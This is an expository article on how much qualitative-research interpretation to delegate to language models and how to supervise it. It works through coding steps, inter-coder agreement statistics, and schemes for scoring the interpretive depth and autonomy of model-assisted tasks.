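# How much interpretation to delegate to language models in qualitative research, and how to supervise it

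## Qualitative analysis and where language models enter it

Qualitative research is the study of people's experiences, actions and beliefs through material such as interviews, field notes and documents. Researchers read this material closely and interpret it, usually with some form of coding, in which they attach a short label, or code, to a passage to record what it is about or what it means. Coding is only part of analysis, as *GenAI Is No Silver Bullet for Qualitative Research in Software Engineering* (2026) points out. Analysis also includes deciding what the codes mean when taken together.

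Qualitative analysis takes a long time. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, return a summary or a list of codes within seconds, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* (2025) attributes much of their appeal to tight resources and pressure to publish. The same paper describes coding as subjective and reflective, and therefore an unlikely candidate for automation. Whether a researcher should delegate a step of the analysis depends a good deal on the step, and the easiest way to see how the steps differ is to follow one passage through them.

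### One passage, from code to claim

Suppose a researcher is interviewing home-care workers whose employer has replaced paper visit notes with tablets. An invented worker tells her:

> "They gave us the tablets so we'd have more time with people. I do my notes in the car now, before I drive home. It's fine. You get used to it."

The researcher's first code might be "writes notes in the car". This is a descriptive code, close to the worker's own words, and a model could suggest it or something similar. Someone still has to decide where the passage begins and ends, and whether the employer's reason for buying the tablets should get its own code. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), human and model coders divided the same interviews into different excerpts. The team compared the two versions and kept the human one because it picked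 out the relevant passages better.

After more interviews, the researcher has heard from workers who finish their notes at the kitchen table and others who do them in the client's hallway on the way out. She now needs a codebook, a list of the study's codes with a definition of each and rules for when it applies. One entry might read: "Record-keeping after visits. Apply when a worker describes writing or finishing notes after leaving the client. Do not apply to general complaints about the tablet." A model could draft this entry and then apply it to several hundred transcripts.

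Writing the definition is a consequential decision, meaning one that can change the findings. The definition has to settle whether the hallway counts, for example. The heading matters too. "Unpaid record-keeping" would add something the worker never said, since the passage doesn't show whether the employer pays for the time in the car. An error that small is easy to miss in a fluent draft, and every later use of the code repeats it.

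A theme is a pattern of meaning that connects many passages or codes. Here it might be "Workers bear the burden of the tablets and have stopped calling it a burden." A model could group the codes and suggest several themes like this one. But "It's fine" is hard to interpret. The worker may mean it, or she may be resigned, or careful about what gets back to her manager. The researcher who interviewed her in person may have heard a pause that the transcript leaves out. Choosing among these readings affects the findings, and so does deciding what to do with the workers who like the quiet of the car.

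The last step is a theoretical claim that extends beyond one employer, such as "Tools that employers introduce to save time can move work to places where nobody counts it." A model could list existing theories that fit or, probably more usefully, search the transcripts for cases that contradict the claim. Judging whether the evidence supports the claim, and how widely it applies, is hard to separate from doing the research itself.

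Teams that have published their procedures delegate different parts of the analysis to language models. In *Agenda-Setting for Sustainable Financing of Medical Education*, ChatGPT-4o summarised transcripts, suggested preliminary codes and flagged inconsistent coding. At least two researchers reviewed everything it returned, and the team developed the themes itself. In *Acceptability of blinded continuous glucose monitoring for people with serious mental illness*, researchers instead coded the transcripts by hand, and a model then sorted the finished codes, rather than the participants' words, into existing theoretical frameworks.

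*Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) describes a narrower use, in which the model extracted information along with verbatim quotations that researchers could check. The researchers compared its extractions for two of the five groups with an independent human analysis before relying on it for the other three. A rule against model-written themes may offer less protection than it seems to if researchers build the themes from codes the model proposed.

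### Kinds of meaning and kinds of coding

The manifest meaning of a passage is what is explicit in it, such as that this worker writes her notes in the car. Its latent meaning is what a reader infers from it, such as that the tablets never saved the time that was promised, or that she has given up objecting. Interpretive depth is how far a task goes beyond what is explicit in the text. It is a matter of degree, and a task can fall between these two readings or go further than both.

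Qualitative studies also differ in where their codes come from. Researchers can fix the codes before reading the material (deductive coding) or build them from it (inductive coding). *Perception, acceptance, and preparedness regarding artificial intelligence among primary care nurses* applied a codebook based on its conceptual framework and earlier literature to written answers from 102 nurses. Many studies combine the two approaches. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* used four topics from the interview guide as a framework and developed the codes within it from the transcripts.

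Deductive coding can require a lot of interpretation, so it is not always safer to delegate than inductive coding. If a researcher decides in advance on a code called "resignation", whoever applies it has to make a latent reading every time, whereas the inductive code "writes notes in the car" requires almost none. Readers who learn only that a model did deductive coding therefore can't tell how much it had to interpret.

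### Whether coders should agree

Qualitative researchers disagree about what a second coder is for. In some traditions, team members code the same material separately and treat agreement as a sign that the codes are clear and consistently applied. Two researchers did this for *When ease of use is not enough*, a study of students' use of AI tools, and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, which is high on the scale explained below. The study of Australian clinicians used a looser version, in which both coders worked through every transcript and settled their differences by discussion, but calculated no agreement statistic.

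Reflexive thematic analysis, developed by Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, treats the researcher's position and judgment as part of how themes come about. Two researchers with different histories may well hear different things in a remark like "It's fine", and pushing them to agree could discard what each of them noticed. Researchers in this tradition therefore do not seek agreement between coders. Some go further and hold that such analysis requires a human researcher throughout (e.g. Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025, *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research*).

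A model fits easily into the first group as another coder. For the study of industrial interfaces, three models (ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5) applied the codebook without access to the researcher's coding or to one another's. *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (2026) raises the possibility of leaving out the human coder if several models agree closely enough. It also cautions that researchers can reflect on how their own background shapes a reading but can hardly do the same for a model whose training data they do not know.

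Reflexive analysis has no such role to fill, but Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace tried to create one in *DeTAILS*, which describes a tool modelled on Braun and Clarke's six phases of analysis. To handle large collections of Reddit posts, they gave the researcher and the model a shared codebook that was editable but fairly stable, and the workflow ended up closer to codebook analysis than to reflexive analysis. Eighteen qualitative researchers tried the tool and found that it sped up their work, but their reflection went mostly into verifying the model's output and less into their own assumptions. This is one tool and one kind of data, but it suggests that adding a model can change a method without anyone deciding to change it.

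### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders, A and B, judge whether "record-keeping after visits" applies to each of 100 excerpts.

| | B applies the code | B does not apply it |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A applies the code** | 15 | 5 |
| **A does not apply it** | 5 | 75 |

They agree on 90 excerpts, so raw agreement is 90%. That figure flatters them, because most excerpts have nothing to do with the code. Each coder applied it to 20 excerpts. If both had scattered those 20 at random, they would on average have coincided on 4 and jointly left 64 blank, for 68% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the coders actually covered:

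kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance matters most for rare codes. If both coders had applied the code to only 2 excerpts, each had applied it alone to 5 others, and neither had applied it to the remaining 88, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would fall to about 0.23.

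F1 takes one coder as the reference. Suppose A is the researcher, used as the reference, and B is a model. The model applied the code to 20 excerpts, and the researcher agrees with 15 of them, so the model's precision is 0.75. The researcher also applied the code to 20 excerpts, of which the model found 15, so its recall is 0.75 too. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is also 0.75. It ignores the 75 excerpts that both left blank, which is convenient when a code is rare. But it assumes that the reference is correct, so the five excerpts that only the model coded count as the model's errors even if the researcher overlooked them.

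Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In this example it also comes to about 0.69. Unlike basic kappa, which compares two coders who have both judged every excerpt, alpha works with any number of coders and with missing codes. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point scale a 1 against a 2 counts less than a 1 against a 5. A team comparing a researcher with three models, one of which left some excerpts uncoded, would want alpha.

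None of these agreement statistics shows that a code is right. Both coders could read "It's fine" as satisfaction in every transcript, agree perfectly and be wrong about most of the workers. This is a practical risk with language models, because two models trained on much the same text may share a misreading. Their agreement is therefore weaker grounds for dropping the human coder than it looks. A team can also raise its kappa by defining codes so literally that coders have little to disagree about, and kappa does not measure what the analysis loses as a result.

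### What researchers do with models, and what worries them

Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty qualitative and mixed-method researchers between June and August 2024 for *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*. Sixteen were PhD students, and nearly all worked at North American universities. Fourteen had explored using a language model to collect or analyse data. Seven had used one to write or edit recruitment and interview materials, and many liked to try out ideas on ChatGPT.

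Coding went less well. One interviewee found the suggested codes too abstract to trust, and another found them uninteresting. The most advanced user worked out categories of gender-based harassment from an initial set of Reddit comments, then built a system that used a model to search a far larger collection for rare examples, but still analysed the results by hand.

Privacy worried the interviewees most. They did not know what companies did with transcripts, and those who studied undocumented immigrants or political exiles ruled out using current tools on such data. They also worried about invented or vague output, and about answers that change with each model update. Some expected models trained largely on Western material to misinterpret people from other backgrounds, and one had seen AI label queer content as hateful.

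Other concerns were about how researchers come to understand their data. Several interviewees said they did so by conducting the interviews and rereading them, and that accents, hesitation and body movement carry meaning that typed words do not. If a model supplies the themes, one asked, "how do I know that I haven't missed something that is potentially interesting?"

The complaints about vague codes are about ChatGPT as it was in mid-2024, and models have improved a great deal since. The worry that researchers will engage less with their data applies to strong models too. It may even grow as models improve, because a convincing list of themes gives researchers less reason to go back to the transcripts.

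In *Voices of Researchers*, a larger study from the same period, Cabanillas-García, Sánchez-Gómez and del Brío-Alonso (2025) asked 214 published qualitative researchers open-ended questions and found similar concerns and widely varying habits. Some participants used models for transcription and translation, and some compared a model's codes with their own. Participants mentioned ChatGPT 66 times, while 82 said they used no such tools or did not know of any. Cabanillas-García and colleagues caution against treating these counts as rates of use among qualitative researchers in general.

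Lumivero's *State of AI in Qualitative Research* (2025), an article updated in October 2026, gives newer figures from the company's 2026 survey: 57% of researchers used AI regularly or occasionally, 87% were concerned about accuracy and invented content, and 61% checked AI output against the source data themselves. Lumivero has an interest in the results because it makes NVivo, a widely used program for qualitative analysis, and the article gives no sample size. More people apparently checked AI output than used AI even occasionally, so the percentages may not all refer to the same group. They are best taken as a rough sign that AI use is now common and that few researchers trust it.

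Attitudes also seem to vary with experience. *Qualitative Research in the Era of AI* reports that early-career researchers welcomed AI for large-scale analysis and for identifying themes, while experienced researchers doubted that using it would preserve reflexivity and context. Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment*, a late-2025 survey of 4,003 US researchers across all academic fields, found that they were deeply divided over AI but broadly agreed that researchers should disclose their use of it.

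## How to judge the interpretive depth of a task

The name of a method, such as deductive coding, is a poor guide to how much interpretation a task needs. In *Depth and Autonomy*, an early draft for a political science conference, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025) propose scoring the task itself. They wrote their questionnaire to code published articles that used language models, and surveyed 56 such articles. A researcher can apply its six depth items just as well to a step she is still planning.

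### The six items

| Item | Scale and anchors |
|---|---|
| Nature of the task | 1 extracting explicit facts; 2 summarising explicit content; 3 applying surface-level codes; 4 finding latent themes or relations; 5 deep interpretation, such as building a typology or theory |
| Ambiguity | 0 the literal content is enough; 1 sarcasm or metaphor matters for some passages; 2 ambiguous language is central, as in detecting irony |
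| Outside context | 0 everything needed is in the prompt; 1 everyday knowledge; 2 knowledge of a field and its terms; 3 specific documents or facts missing from the prompt |
| Reasoning | 0 copying or reformatting; 1 applying one rule; 2 following several steps, such as coding with a rubric; 3 inferring what is unstated; 4 synthesising across items or weighing trade-offs |
| Framework | 1 fixed in advance; 2 a starting set of codes that can grow; 3 emerging from the data |
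| Unit of analysis | 1 word; 2 sentence; 3 paragraph or chunk; 4 whole document; 5 several documents or a corpus |

Coders score ambiguity, context and reasoning by what the task requires, so a joke in a tweet raises the ambiguity score only if understanding it is necessary to label the tweet correctly. The unit of analysis is the piece of text the model handles at one time. An interview given to the model whole counts as a single document, but the same interview cut into pieces counts as chunks. Tweets, headlines and reviews count as paragraphs, however short they are.

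The first item is the hardest to score. The questionnaire's rule of thumb gives a 3 to predefined surface labels, a 4 to discovering or organising latent themes across passages, and a 5 to new concepts or theory. "Surface" is broad here and includes judging sentiment and placing a text on a left-to-right political scale with a rubric. The rule doesn't cover predefined codes for latent meaning, such as "resignation". These probably fit better at 4, because the full description of that level includes "deeper qualitative coding".

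Sanaei and Rajabzadeh combine the items by rescaling each to between 0 and 1 and taking the unweighted average. The rescaled value is the score minus the lowest possible score, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. A 3 on the five-point task item becomes (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

### Two tasks scored

Suppose one model sorts tweets into a fixed list of topics such as health and the economy, and another looks for latent themes across a set of interviews.

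| Item | Sorting tweets: score | Rescaled | Interview themes: score | Rescaled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nature of the task | 3 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Outside context | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Reasoning | 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Framework | 1 | 0.00 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Unit of analysis | 3 | 0.50 | 5 | 1.00 |
| **Average** | | **0.25** | | **0.82** |

Some disagreement over individual scores would not close the gap between the two tasks, but it could close a smaller one. For example, a coder who thinks that sorting tweets takes everyday knowledge would give it a 1 for outside context, raising its average to 0.31. Missing information also changes the result, because Sanaei and Rajabzadeh average only the items they can score from a paper. If an article on the interview task left out whether its themes were fixed or emergent, the score would drop from 0.82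 to 0.78 for the same work.

Models can misapply the items too. When Sanaei and Rajabzadeh had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b code the articles in their survey, it classed sorting tweets into predefined issue categories as information extraction. That is a rating of 1, but the correct rating on the questionnaire is 3, and the error would lower the tweet task's score to 0.17. They ran the model five times on each paper, and all five runs made the same error in cases like this. GPT-5 did better overall but still needed worked examples to get such cases right. A researcher who has a model rate the depth of her design should therefore check the ratings herself, even if repeated runs agree.

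### Should a longer text count as a deeper one?

Averaging six items gives each a weight of one sixth. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices such as country rankings, points out that equal weighting is still a choice of weights. Equal weighting implies that all the items are worth the same, and it can hide a lack of evidence that they are.

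The averaging produces some odd results. Going from surface codes to theory-building raises the first item from 3 to 5 and adds 0.08 to the average, less than the 0.125 added by going from single sentences to a whole corpus. Items with shorter scales also have bigger steps, so replacing a fixed framework with an emergent one adds 0.17, four times as much as going from surface codes to latent themes.

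Two tasks from the home-care study show how this can change a ranking. In the first, a model lists the topics that workers mention explicitly across forty transcripts, with no preset categories. Reasonable scores, in the order of the table, are 3, 0, 0, 4, 3 and 5, for an average of 0.58. In the second, a model reads one excerpt at a time and decides whether a fixed code for resignation applies to remarks like "It's fine. You get used to it." Reasonable scores are 4, 2, 1, 3, 1 and 3, for an average of 0.56. Listing topics therefore ranks as slightly deeper than coding for resignation, even though the coding requires judging what a worker means but doesn't say. Removing the unit of analysis item reverses the order, with averages of 0.50 and 0.57. Removing the framework item as well widens the gap to 0.38 and 0.71.

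Sanaei and Rajabzadeh's own account of scope is a reason to doubt the unit item. They list scope of analysis as a separate dimension from depth, and hold that a broader context allows deeper interpretation but doesn't require it. They also argue that depth and autonomy together capture much of what the other dimensions would predict. That may be true of typical studies, where deep questions and large bodies of text often go together, but it is a weak reason to score a particular task as deeper because its input is long.

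Lindgren, Lundman and Graneheim (2020), in *Abstraction and interpretation during the qualitative content analysis process*, distinguish how general a category is from how much interpretation went into it. Their example uses codes from people's descriptions of low blood sugar attacks, including "heart palpitations", "sweaty" and "out of control". "Physical symptoms" is a very general heading for some of these codes, but it conveys little about the experience. "Unpredictable symptoms" covers more of the codes and conveys more about what the attacks are like. A model that produces broad headings from a large corpus may therefore have done very little interpreting.

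It is still useful to record the unit. Lindgren and colleagues note that researchers tend to work with longer passages when they study complex experiences, and that passages cut too short can lose their context and meaning. "It's fine" is nearly impossible to interpret on its own, but a longer text can make it easier, for instance if the worker says ten minutes later that she has given up complaining. The length of the text affects the quality of the analysis, but it doesn't consistently raise or lower the interpretive depth.

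The scoring items also overlap. Finding themes across interviews earns points for connecting passages, synthesising across items, letting the framework emerge and using many documents, which partly counts the same thing four times. The OECD handbook calls this double counting, but adds that two correlated indicators can measure different things and both be worth including. The framework item also partly measures autonomy, because a model that devises the categories itself is making a consequential decision, however shallow the categories are.

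Sanaei and Rajabzadeh present the average as a descriptive summary, and it works well enough for sorting a large set of articles. The six separate scores are more useful for a decision about one task. The resignation task averages 0.56 but scores the maximum on ambiguity, so a researcher who saw only the average would not know to concentrate her checking there.

### A deep question can have a shallow step

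Sanaei and Rajabzadeh distinguish the depth of a research question from the depth of the operation a researcher gives the model. The operation depends on the protocol, meaning the researcher's instructions, examples and permitted outputs. They are not entirely consistent, since they also say that the study's aim determines depth. But the six items score what the model does, so a score applies to an operation rather than a whole study.

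Suppose a researcher asks a deep question: why have the home-care workers stopped objecting to the tablets? If she asks the model which workers sound resigned, the model makes the latent reading. She could instead have it copy out, word for word, every sentence in which workers say where they write their notes, and then interpret those sentences herself. Scored on whole transcripts, the copying operation gets 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4, for an average of about 0.13.

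The second design leaves the interpretation to the researcher, but the model's step isn't harmless. The remark "It's fine" isn't about where anyone writes notes, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would leave it out. The researcher would then be looking for resignation in a file without the best evidence of it. A low depth score means that a step is easy to check against the text, but mistakes in the instruction can still have large effects on the findings.

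A prompt can also call for more interpretation than the research question needs. A researcher who only needs to know which features of the tablet the workers mention might ask a model, "What do they think of the tablets?" She could get back a page on frustration, loyalty and fear of management. Restricting the output to the names of features, each with a quotation, would limit the interpretation to what her question requires.

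One of Sanaei and Rajabzadeh's examples falls between extraction and overall interpretation. They look for elements of constitutional thought in a letter that Ali ibn Abi Talib, the fourth caliph and first Shia imam, wrote to his governor for Egypt in 659. They have the model take one defined element at a time, determine whether it is present, and quote the passages that support the answer. Each operation is narrower than the overall question but still far from extraction, because the model has to decide whether a seventh-century instruction to hold public audiences counts as a limit on power in the modern sense.

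### Levels of meaning and levels of modeling

Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation*, classify the claim that comes out of an analysis instead of the demands of the task. They use two scales with four levels each. The first, meaning-making, is about how far a claim goes beyond what the text says. The home-care study could produce a claim at every level:

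| Level | Example claim | Standard of quality |
|---|---|---|
| M1, descriptive | The worker writes her notes in the car before driving home. | Is it faithful to the source? |
| M2, categorical | Workers finish their notes in three kinds of place: the car, the home and the client's hallway. | Are the categories coherent, and do they cover the material? |
| M3, interpretive | The worker has stopped expecting the tablets to save her time. | Does the evidence support the inference, and does it hold up against other readings? |
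| M4, theoretical | The tablets have turned record-keeping into invisible work. | Does the theory suit the case, and has the researcher applied it with discipline? |

Pi and colleagues give a test for each boundary. A claim moves from M1 to M2 when it introduces categories that a researcher could reuse on other passages. It moves to M3 when it asserts something unstated that makes sense of the situation, such as a goal, a norm or a tension. Under what they call an external-lens test, a claim is M3 if a competent reader could reach the meaning with ordinary knowledge of the situation, and M4 if it depends on a specialised concept from outside the material, such as "invisible work", a sociological term for labour that an organisation relies on without recognising it. For a claim to count as M4, the theory must shape the findings, not just be cited in the introduction.

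By this test, a claim can be very general without being theoretical. For example, the claim that time-saving tools can move work to places where nobody counts it is probably M3, because a reader needs no special vocabulary to reach it.

The second scale, modeling, has nothing to do with language models. It is about the kind of structure that an analysis builds from its claims:

- **D1, a static map**, shows what goes with what, such as the places where workers write notes and the complaints that belong to each. The standard is how well the structure organises the material.
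- **D2, a timeline**, puts things in order: the tablets arrive, the notes move to the car, the complaints stop. The order has to be right, and the boundaries between stages clear.
- **D3, a causal account**, adds that one thing produces another, for example that short visits push the notes into the worker's own time. It needs evidence of a mechanism and of its direction.
- **D4, a feedback model**, depends on a process that feeds itself. Because nobody counts the time in the car, visits look shorter than they are, so managers schedule more of them, which leaves even less time for notes. The researcher needs evidence for every link, including the one that closes the loop.

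Crossing the two scales gives sixteen combinations. An interpretive claim such as the worker's resignation could be one entry on a map, the last stage of a timeline, the effect of a cause or part of a loop, and each version needs different evidence. Pi and colleagues also place established methods on the grid, but warn that a method's name doesn't determine where a particular study belongs. Content analysis usually produces M1 or M2 claims in a static map. Grounded theory, which builds explanations up from the data, tends to produce M3 or M4 claims, often in a causal account.

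A researcher can use this to decide on the level before she starts. If she asks a model to "analyse these interviews", she leaves the level to the model. Asking for M2 categories in a static map makes it clear to everyone that a sentence about the workers' motives goes too far. *Position*, a later version of the paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, mainly proposes that researchers specify the level explicitly.

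### Where human studies and automated systems fall

To see where existing work sits on the grid, Pi and colleagues annotated 300 papers by hand. They drew 231 at random from 32,321 candidates found through many Google Scholar searches. These were qualitative studies in which people did the analysis. The team found the other 69 by following citations. These were computational papers that proposed new ways to automate some part of qualitative analysis. At least two of three annotators judged each paper's main output, and they settled disagreements by discussion. For the computational papers, they counted only what the automated components did.

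Most of the human studies made interpretive or theoretical claims (M3 or M4), usually as a map, a timeline or a causal account. Few built feedback models. The computational papers mostly produced maps and timelines, and made mostly descriptive or categorical claims, with an occasional interpretive one. Hardly any human study combined a causal or feedback model with shallow claims, which makes sense because it is hard to explain why something happens without making inferences.

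This is evidence of what people have built, and much weaker evidence of what models can do. Some of Pi and colleagues' examples of the descriptive level predate today's language models, including a 2017 system that searched news reports for the names of people killed by police. Papers that propose new tools also differ from papers in which researchers use ordinary chatbots on their own data. Pi and colleagues caution that their sample describes the papers they found, not the whole field.

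Pi and colleagues also tested whether the definitions were clear enough for someone else to apply. They gave GPT-5.2 the definitions without the human labels and had it rate a sample of the human studies. It matched the annotators on 85% of papers for meaning-making and 94% for modeling. These are good results, but the sample had only 35 papers. None was at M1 and 21 were at M4, so a rater who always answered "M4" would have scored 60% on meaning-making. They report kappas of 0.744 and 0.906 after weighting each level equally, so on the meaning-making scale the three M2 papers counted as much as the 21 M4 papers.

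Some of the boundaries still look unclear. Pi and colleagues discuss two papers in detail as feedback models, one on life skills in sport and one on the COVID-19 crisis, but also include both in their list of causal models. This may just be an editing mistake. A study of barriers to financial stability is harder to classify. They label it M4 because it connects health, race and local infrastructure, but they name no outside theory that produced its findings, so under the external-lens test it could well be M3. They acknowledge that both people and models make the most mistakes at the boundary between M3 and M4.

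### Where the two schemes disagree

Both schemes rank sorting tweets below finding latent themes, but they differ on the tasks in between. We can add another such task, in which a model applies a fixed code for invisible work, with a definition and rules, to one excerpt at a time. This task might score 4, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 3 on the six items.

| Task | Average of the six items | Level of meaning |
|---|---:|---|
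| Sorting tweets into fixed topics | 0.25 | M2 |
| Applying a fixed code for invisible work | 0.49 | M4 |
| Applying a fixed code for resignation | 0.56 | M3 |
| Listing explicit topics across forty transcripts | 0.58 | M2 |
| Finding latent themes across interviews | 0.82 | M3 |

The code for invisible work has the highest of Pi and colleagues' levels of meaning but the second-lowest average on Sanaei and Rajabzadeh's items. It gets no points on those items for the theory behind it, because someone other than the model chose the theory and wrote the rules, and only new concepts can get the top task score. This scoring is reasonable for estimating how much the model has to work out. Pi and colleagues' level is a better guide to what a reader must accept before believing the finding, including that invisible work is the right concept for these workers.

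The list of explicit topics has the opposite problem. It is only M2 but scores 0.58 because the corpus is large and the framework is open. The term "thematic analysis" is also confusing. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh use it for latent themes, the fourth of their five task levels, while Pi and colleagues place the method's usual output at M2 and only its more reflexive forms at M3. Two teams could therefore both report that a model did thematic analysis but mean quite different amounts of interpretation.

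The six items also barely measure modeling. Causal accounts that go beyond the text appear among the examples for the top task score, but timelines and feedback have no item of their own. A model that put explicitly dated events in order would be doing M1 work in a D2 structure, but its average score would not reflect that structure.

The level of meaning seems the better starting point for planning a study, because the researcher has to state what kind of claim she wants to make, and the level comes with a standard for judging that claim. She can then use the items on ambiguity, context and reasoning to see why a particular step might go wrong.

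Neither rating measures risk. Pi and colleagues suggest that models may be fairly reliable at M1 and M2 and with maps and timelines, and that errors increase with deeper claims and more ambitious structures, so they would often allow automation at the lower levels and keep sustained human judgment at the higher ones. But they call this pattern "one plausible hypothesis", and their annotation study doesn't test it, because it records what papers produced, not how often the results were wrong. They also note that models can make plausible-looking mistakes even with fairly mechanical material such as operational logs.

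Evidence that models handle deep tasks well would not persuade everyone to delegate them. *LLMs for Qualitative and Mixed-Methods Social Network Analysis* (2026) recommends that researchers keep interpretive authority however capable models turn out to be, on the grounds that this authority is part of what makes the research qualitative.

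## How to measure the autonomy a design gives the model

A researcher who wants to keep interpretive authority needs to know which decisions her design leaves to the model. Autonomy is the extent to which the model, rather than a person, makes the consequential decisions in an analysis. It is different from freedom over the format of the output. Suppose the researcher in the home-care study tells a model to return one word per transcript, "resigned" or "content", and then counts the answers. The model has only two possible outputs, but it makes the most important decision in her study. If she instead asks for loose notes on what to reread, the model can write almost anything but decides much less. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh likewise use reduced autonomy to mean less freedom over consequential decisions, not fewer choices.

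In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as something developers choose, separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. They rank designs by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to an observer who can only switch the agent off.

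Their ranking measures how involved the user is, which is not quite the same as who decides. Feng and colleagues also point out a difficulty with approval, since an agent that asks permission only for consequential actions has to recognise which ones they are. In the home-care study, a model could mistake the question of whether notes written in a client's hallway count as "record-keeping after visits" for a detail of wording. It is safer for the researcher to list, before the model starts, the decisions she wants to make herself.

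### Assistant, delegate or trustee

Sanaei and Rajabzadeh describe a range of autonomy from "assistant" to "delegate" to "trustee", but they don't define the three roles. They wrote for a political science conference, so the last two names probably come from theories of representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, a delegate follows the expressed preferences of constituents, while a trustee follows their own understanding of the best course.

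In coding, an assistant suggests that the hallway passage might belong under record-keeping, and the researcher decides. A delegate applies the researcher's rule that the hallway counts, and its codes go into the dataset. A trustee decides whether the hallway should count. A model can shift from delegate to trustee when the codebook doesn't cover a case. For example, the codebook may not say how to code a worker dictating her notes while the client is still talking to her at the door. A model with no instruction to stop will then make up a rule.

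Sanaei and Rajabzadeh want models to remain assistants. Under their bounded-autonomy principle, a model may propose candidates, summarise evidence and point out contrasts. It should cite the text behind each suggestion, flag uncertainty and pass hard judgments to the researcher. The researcher decides on codes and categories, resolves conflicts and connects the findings to theory. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh compare the model to a competent second-year student assistant, who needs a rubric, worked examples and narrow tasks. They consider these limits most important for deep interpretation, which they would still let models do if researchers split the work into stages and supervise them.

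They give two reasons for this. One is that models are unreliable when a reading depends on context, and often confident when they are wrong. The evidence they cite is from 2025 or earlier, and this reason gets weaker as models improve. The other is accountability. A lead researcher answers for claims she developed with assistants' help, and better models don't change that. But lead researchers also let experienced assistants code without approving every label. Accountability is a good reason for the researcher to choose deliberately what she delegates, but a weaker one for making every coding decision herself. Doing that over several hundred transcripts would use up most of the time the model saves.

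### The autonomy items

The questionnaire that Sanaei and Rajabzadeh use to score depth also has items on autonomy. Four of them describe how the researcher and the model divide the work:

| Item | Scale and anchors |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding | 0 the model plans everything from an overall goal; 1 the researcher gives an objective and the model plans most steps; 2 the researcher gives an outline and leaves some freedom; 3 the researcher gives detailed steps or a fixed codebook |
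| Supervision | 0 review only at the end; 1 occasional spot checks; 2 scheduled checkpoints with possible edits; 3 approval required at each step |
| Iteration | 0 a single pass; 1 small changes to the prompt and a rerun; 2 several rounds in which the researcher refines the scheme and the model recodes; 3 continuous back-and-forth |
| Instruction mode | Unranked: interactive chat; a fixed prompt or template; an agentic system that plans and uses tools |

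Scaffolding covers the whole pipeline, not just the final prompt. The questionnaire's example of a score of 1 is a request to identify three themes and give quotes.

Instruction mode has no numerical scores, and its place in the autonomy index is unclear. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh list scaffolding, supervision and iteration as the parts of the index, then add that instruction mode "contributes to the autonomy item set as implemented", without explaining how. Instruction mode is probably best recorded separately, because a chat can range from close direction to a single vague request.

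### Two designs scored

As with depth, we rescale each score to between 0 and 1 and then take the average. On all three numbered items, a higher score means more human control, so we subtract the average from 1 to measure autonomy. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh don't mention this reversal, so it is our interpretation of their method, but without it the most tightly supervised designs would get the highest autonomy scores.

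Suppose a researcher sends a model all her interviews, asks for three themes in a single prompt, and reads the finished answer. Another writes a detailed codebook, approves the model's work at every step, and goes through several rounds of revision and recoding.

| Item | One prompt: score | Rescaled | Codebook with approval: score | Rescaled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scaffolding | 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 1.00 |
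| Supervision | 0 | 0.00 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Iteration | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Average (human control) | | 0.11 | | 0.89 |
| **Autonomy (1 − average)** | | **0.89** | | **0.11** |

The scores for these two designs match what most people would say, but mixed designs are harder to score. Suppose the home-care researcher writes every definition in the codebook herself, has the model apply it in a single pass, and spot-checks a few transcripts. She scores 3, 1 and 0, for an autonomy of 0.56. A colleague gives the model an outline ("draft a codebook, apply it, group the results") and has it refine its definitions and recode over several rounds. At scheduled checkpoints he corrects individual codes but never looks at the definitions. He scores 2, 2 and 2, for an autonomy of 0.33. By this measure his model has less autonomy than hers, even though his decided what all the categories mean.

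The items measure how much a person does, but not which decisions the person makes. Iteration is probably the weakest item, because ten rounds of revision could mean that a researcher kept correcting the model or that she kept accepting its suggestions. It is useful to supplement the score with a list of who divided the transcripts into excerpts, who defined each code, who settled the hallway question, and who stated the theme. The list takes a few minutes to write, and it would have immediately shown the difference between these two designs.

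### Different autonomy at different stages

One autonomy score for a whole study can also hide large differences between its stages. *Structuring Human-AI Productive Interdependence by Strategic Level of Automation Selection* (Zhou, Meijer-Irons and Murillo, 2026) sets the level of automation separately for each stage, based on how much damage an error would do to the final analysis and how hard it is to check the model's work. If either is high, the model should get less autonomy.

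They applied this to a Google survey of employees about internal software, which produced about 10,000 comments each time it ran. A researcher defined the codebook and coded 100 examples, the model coded the next 900 comments, and the team checked all 900 by hand. The model then coded most of the comments at levels 7 to 10 of a ten-level automation scale, meaning it acted without waiting for approval, and gave clues and reasoning for its codes. For themes, it worked at level 4, suggesting clusters, with quotations, for the researcher to accept, reject or reinterpret.

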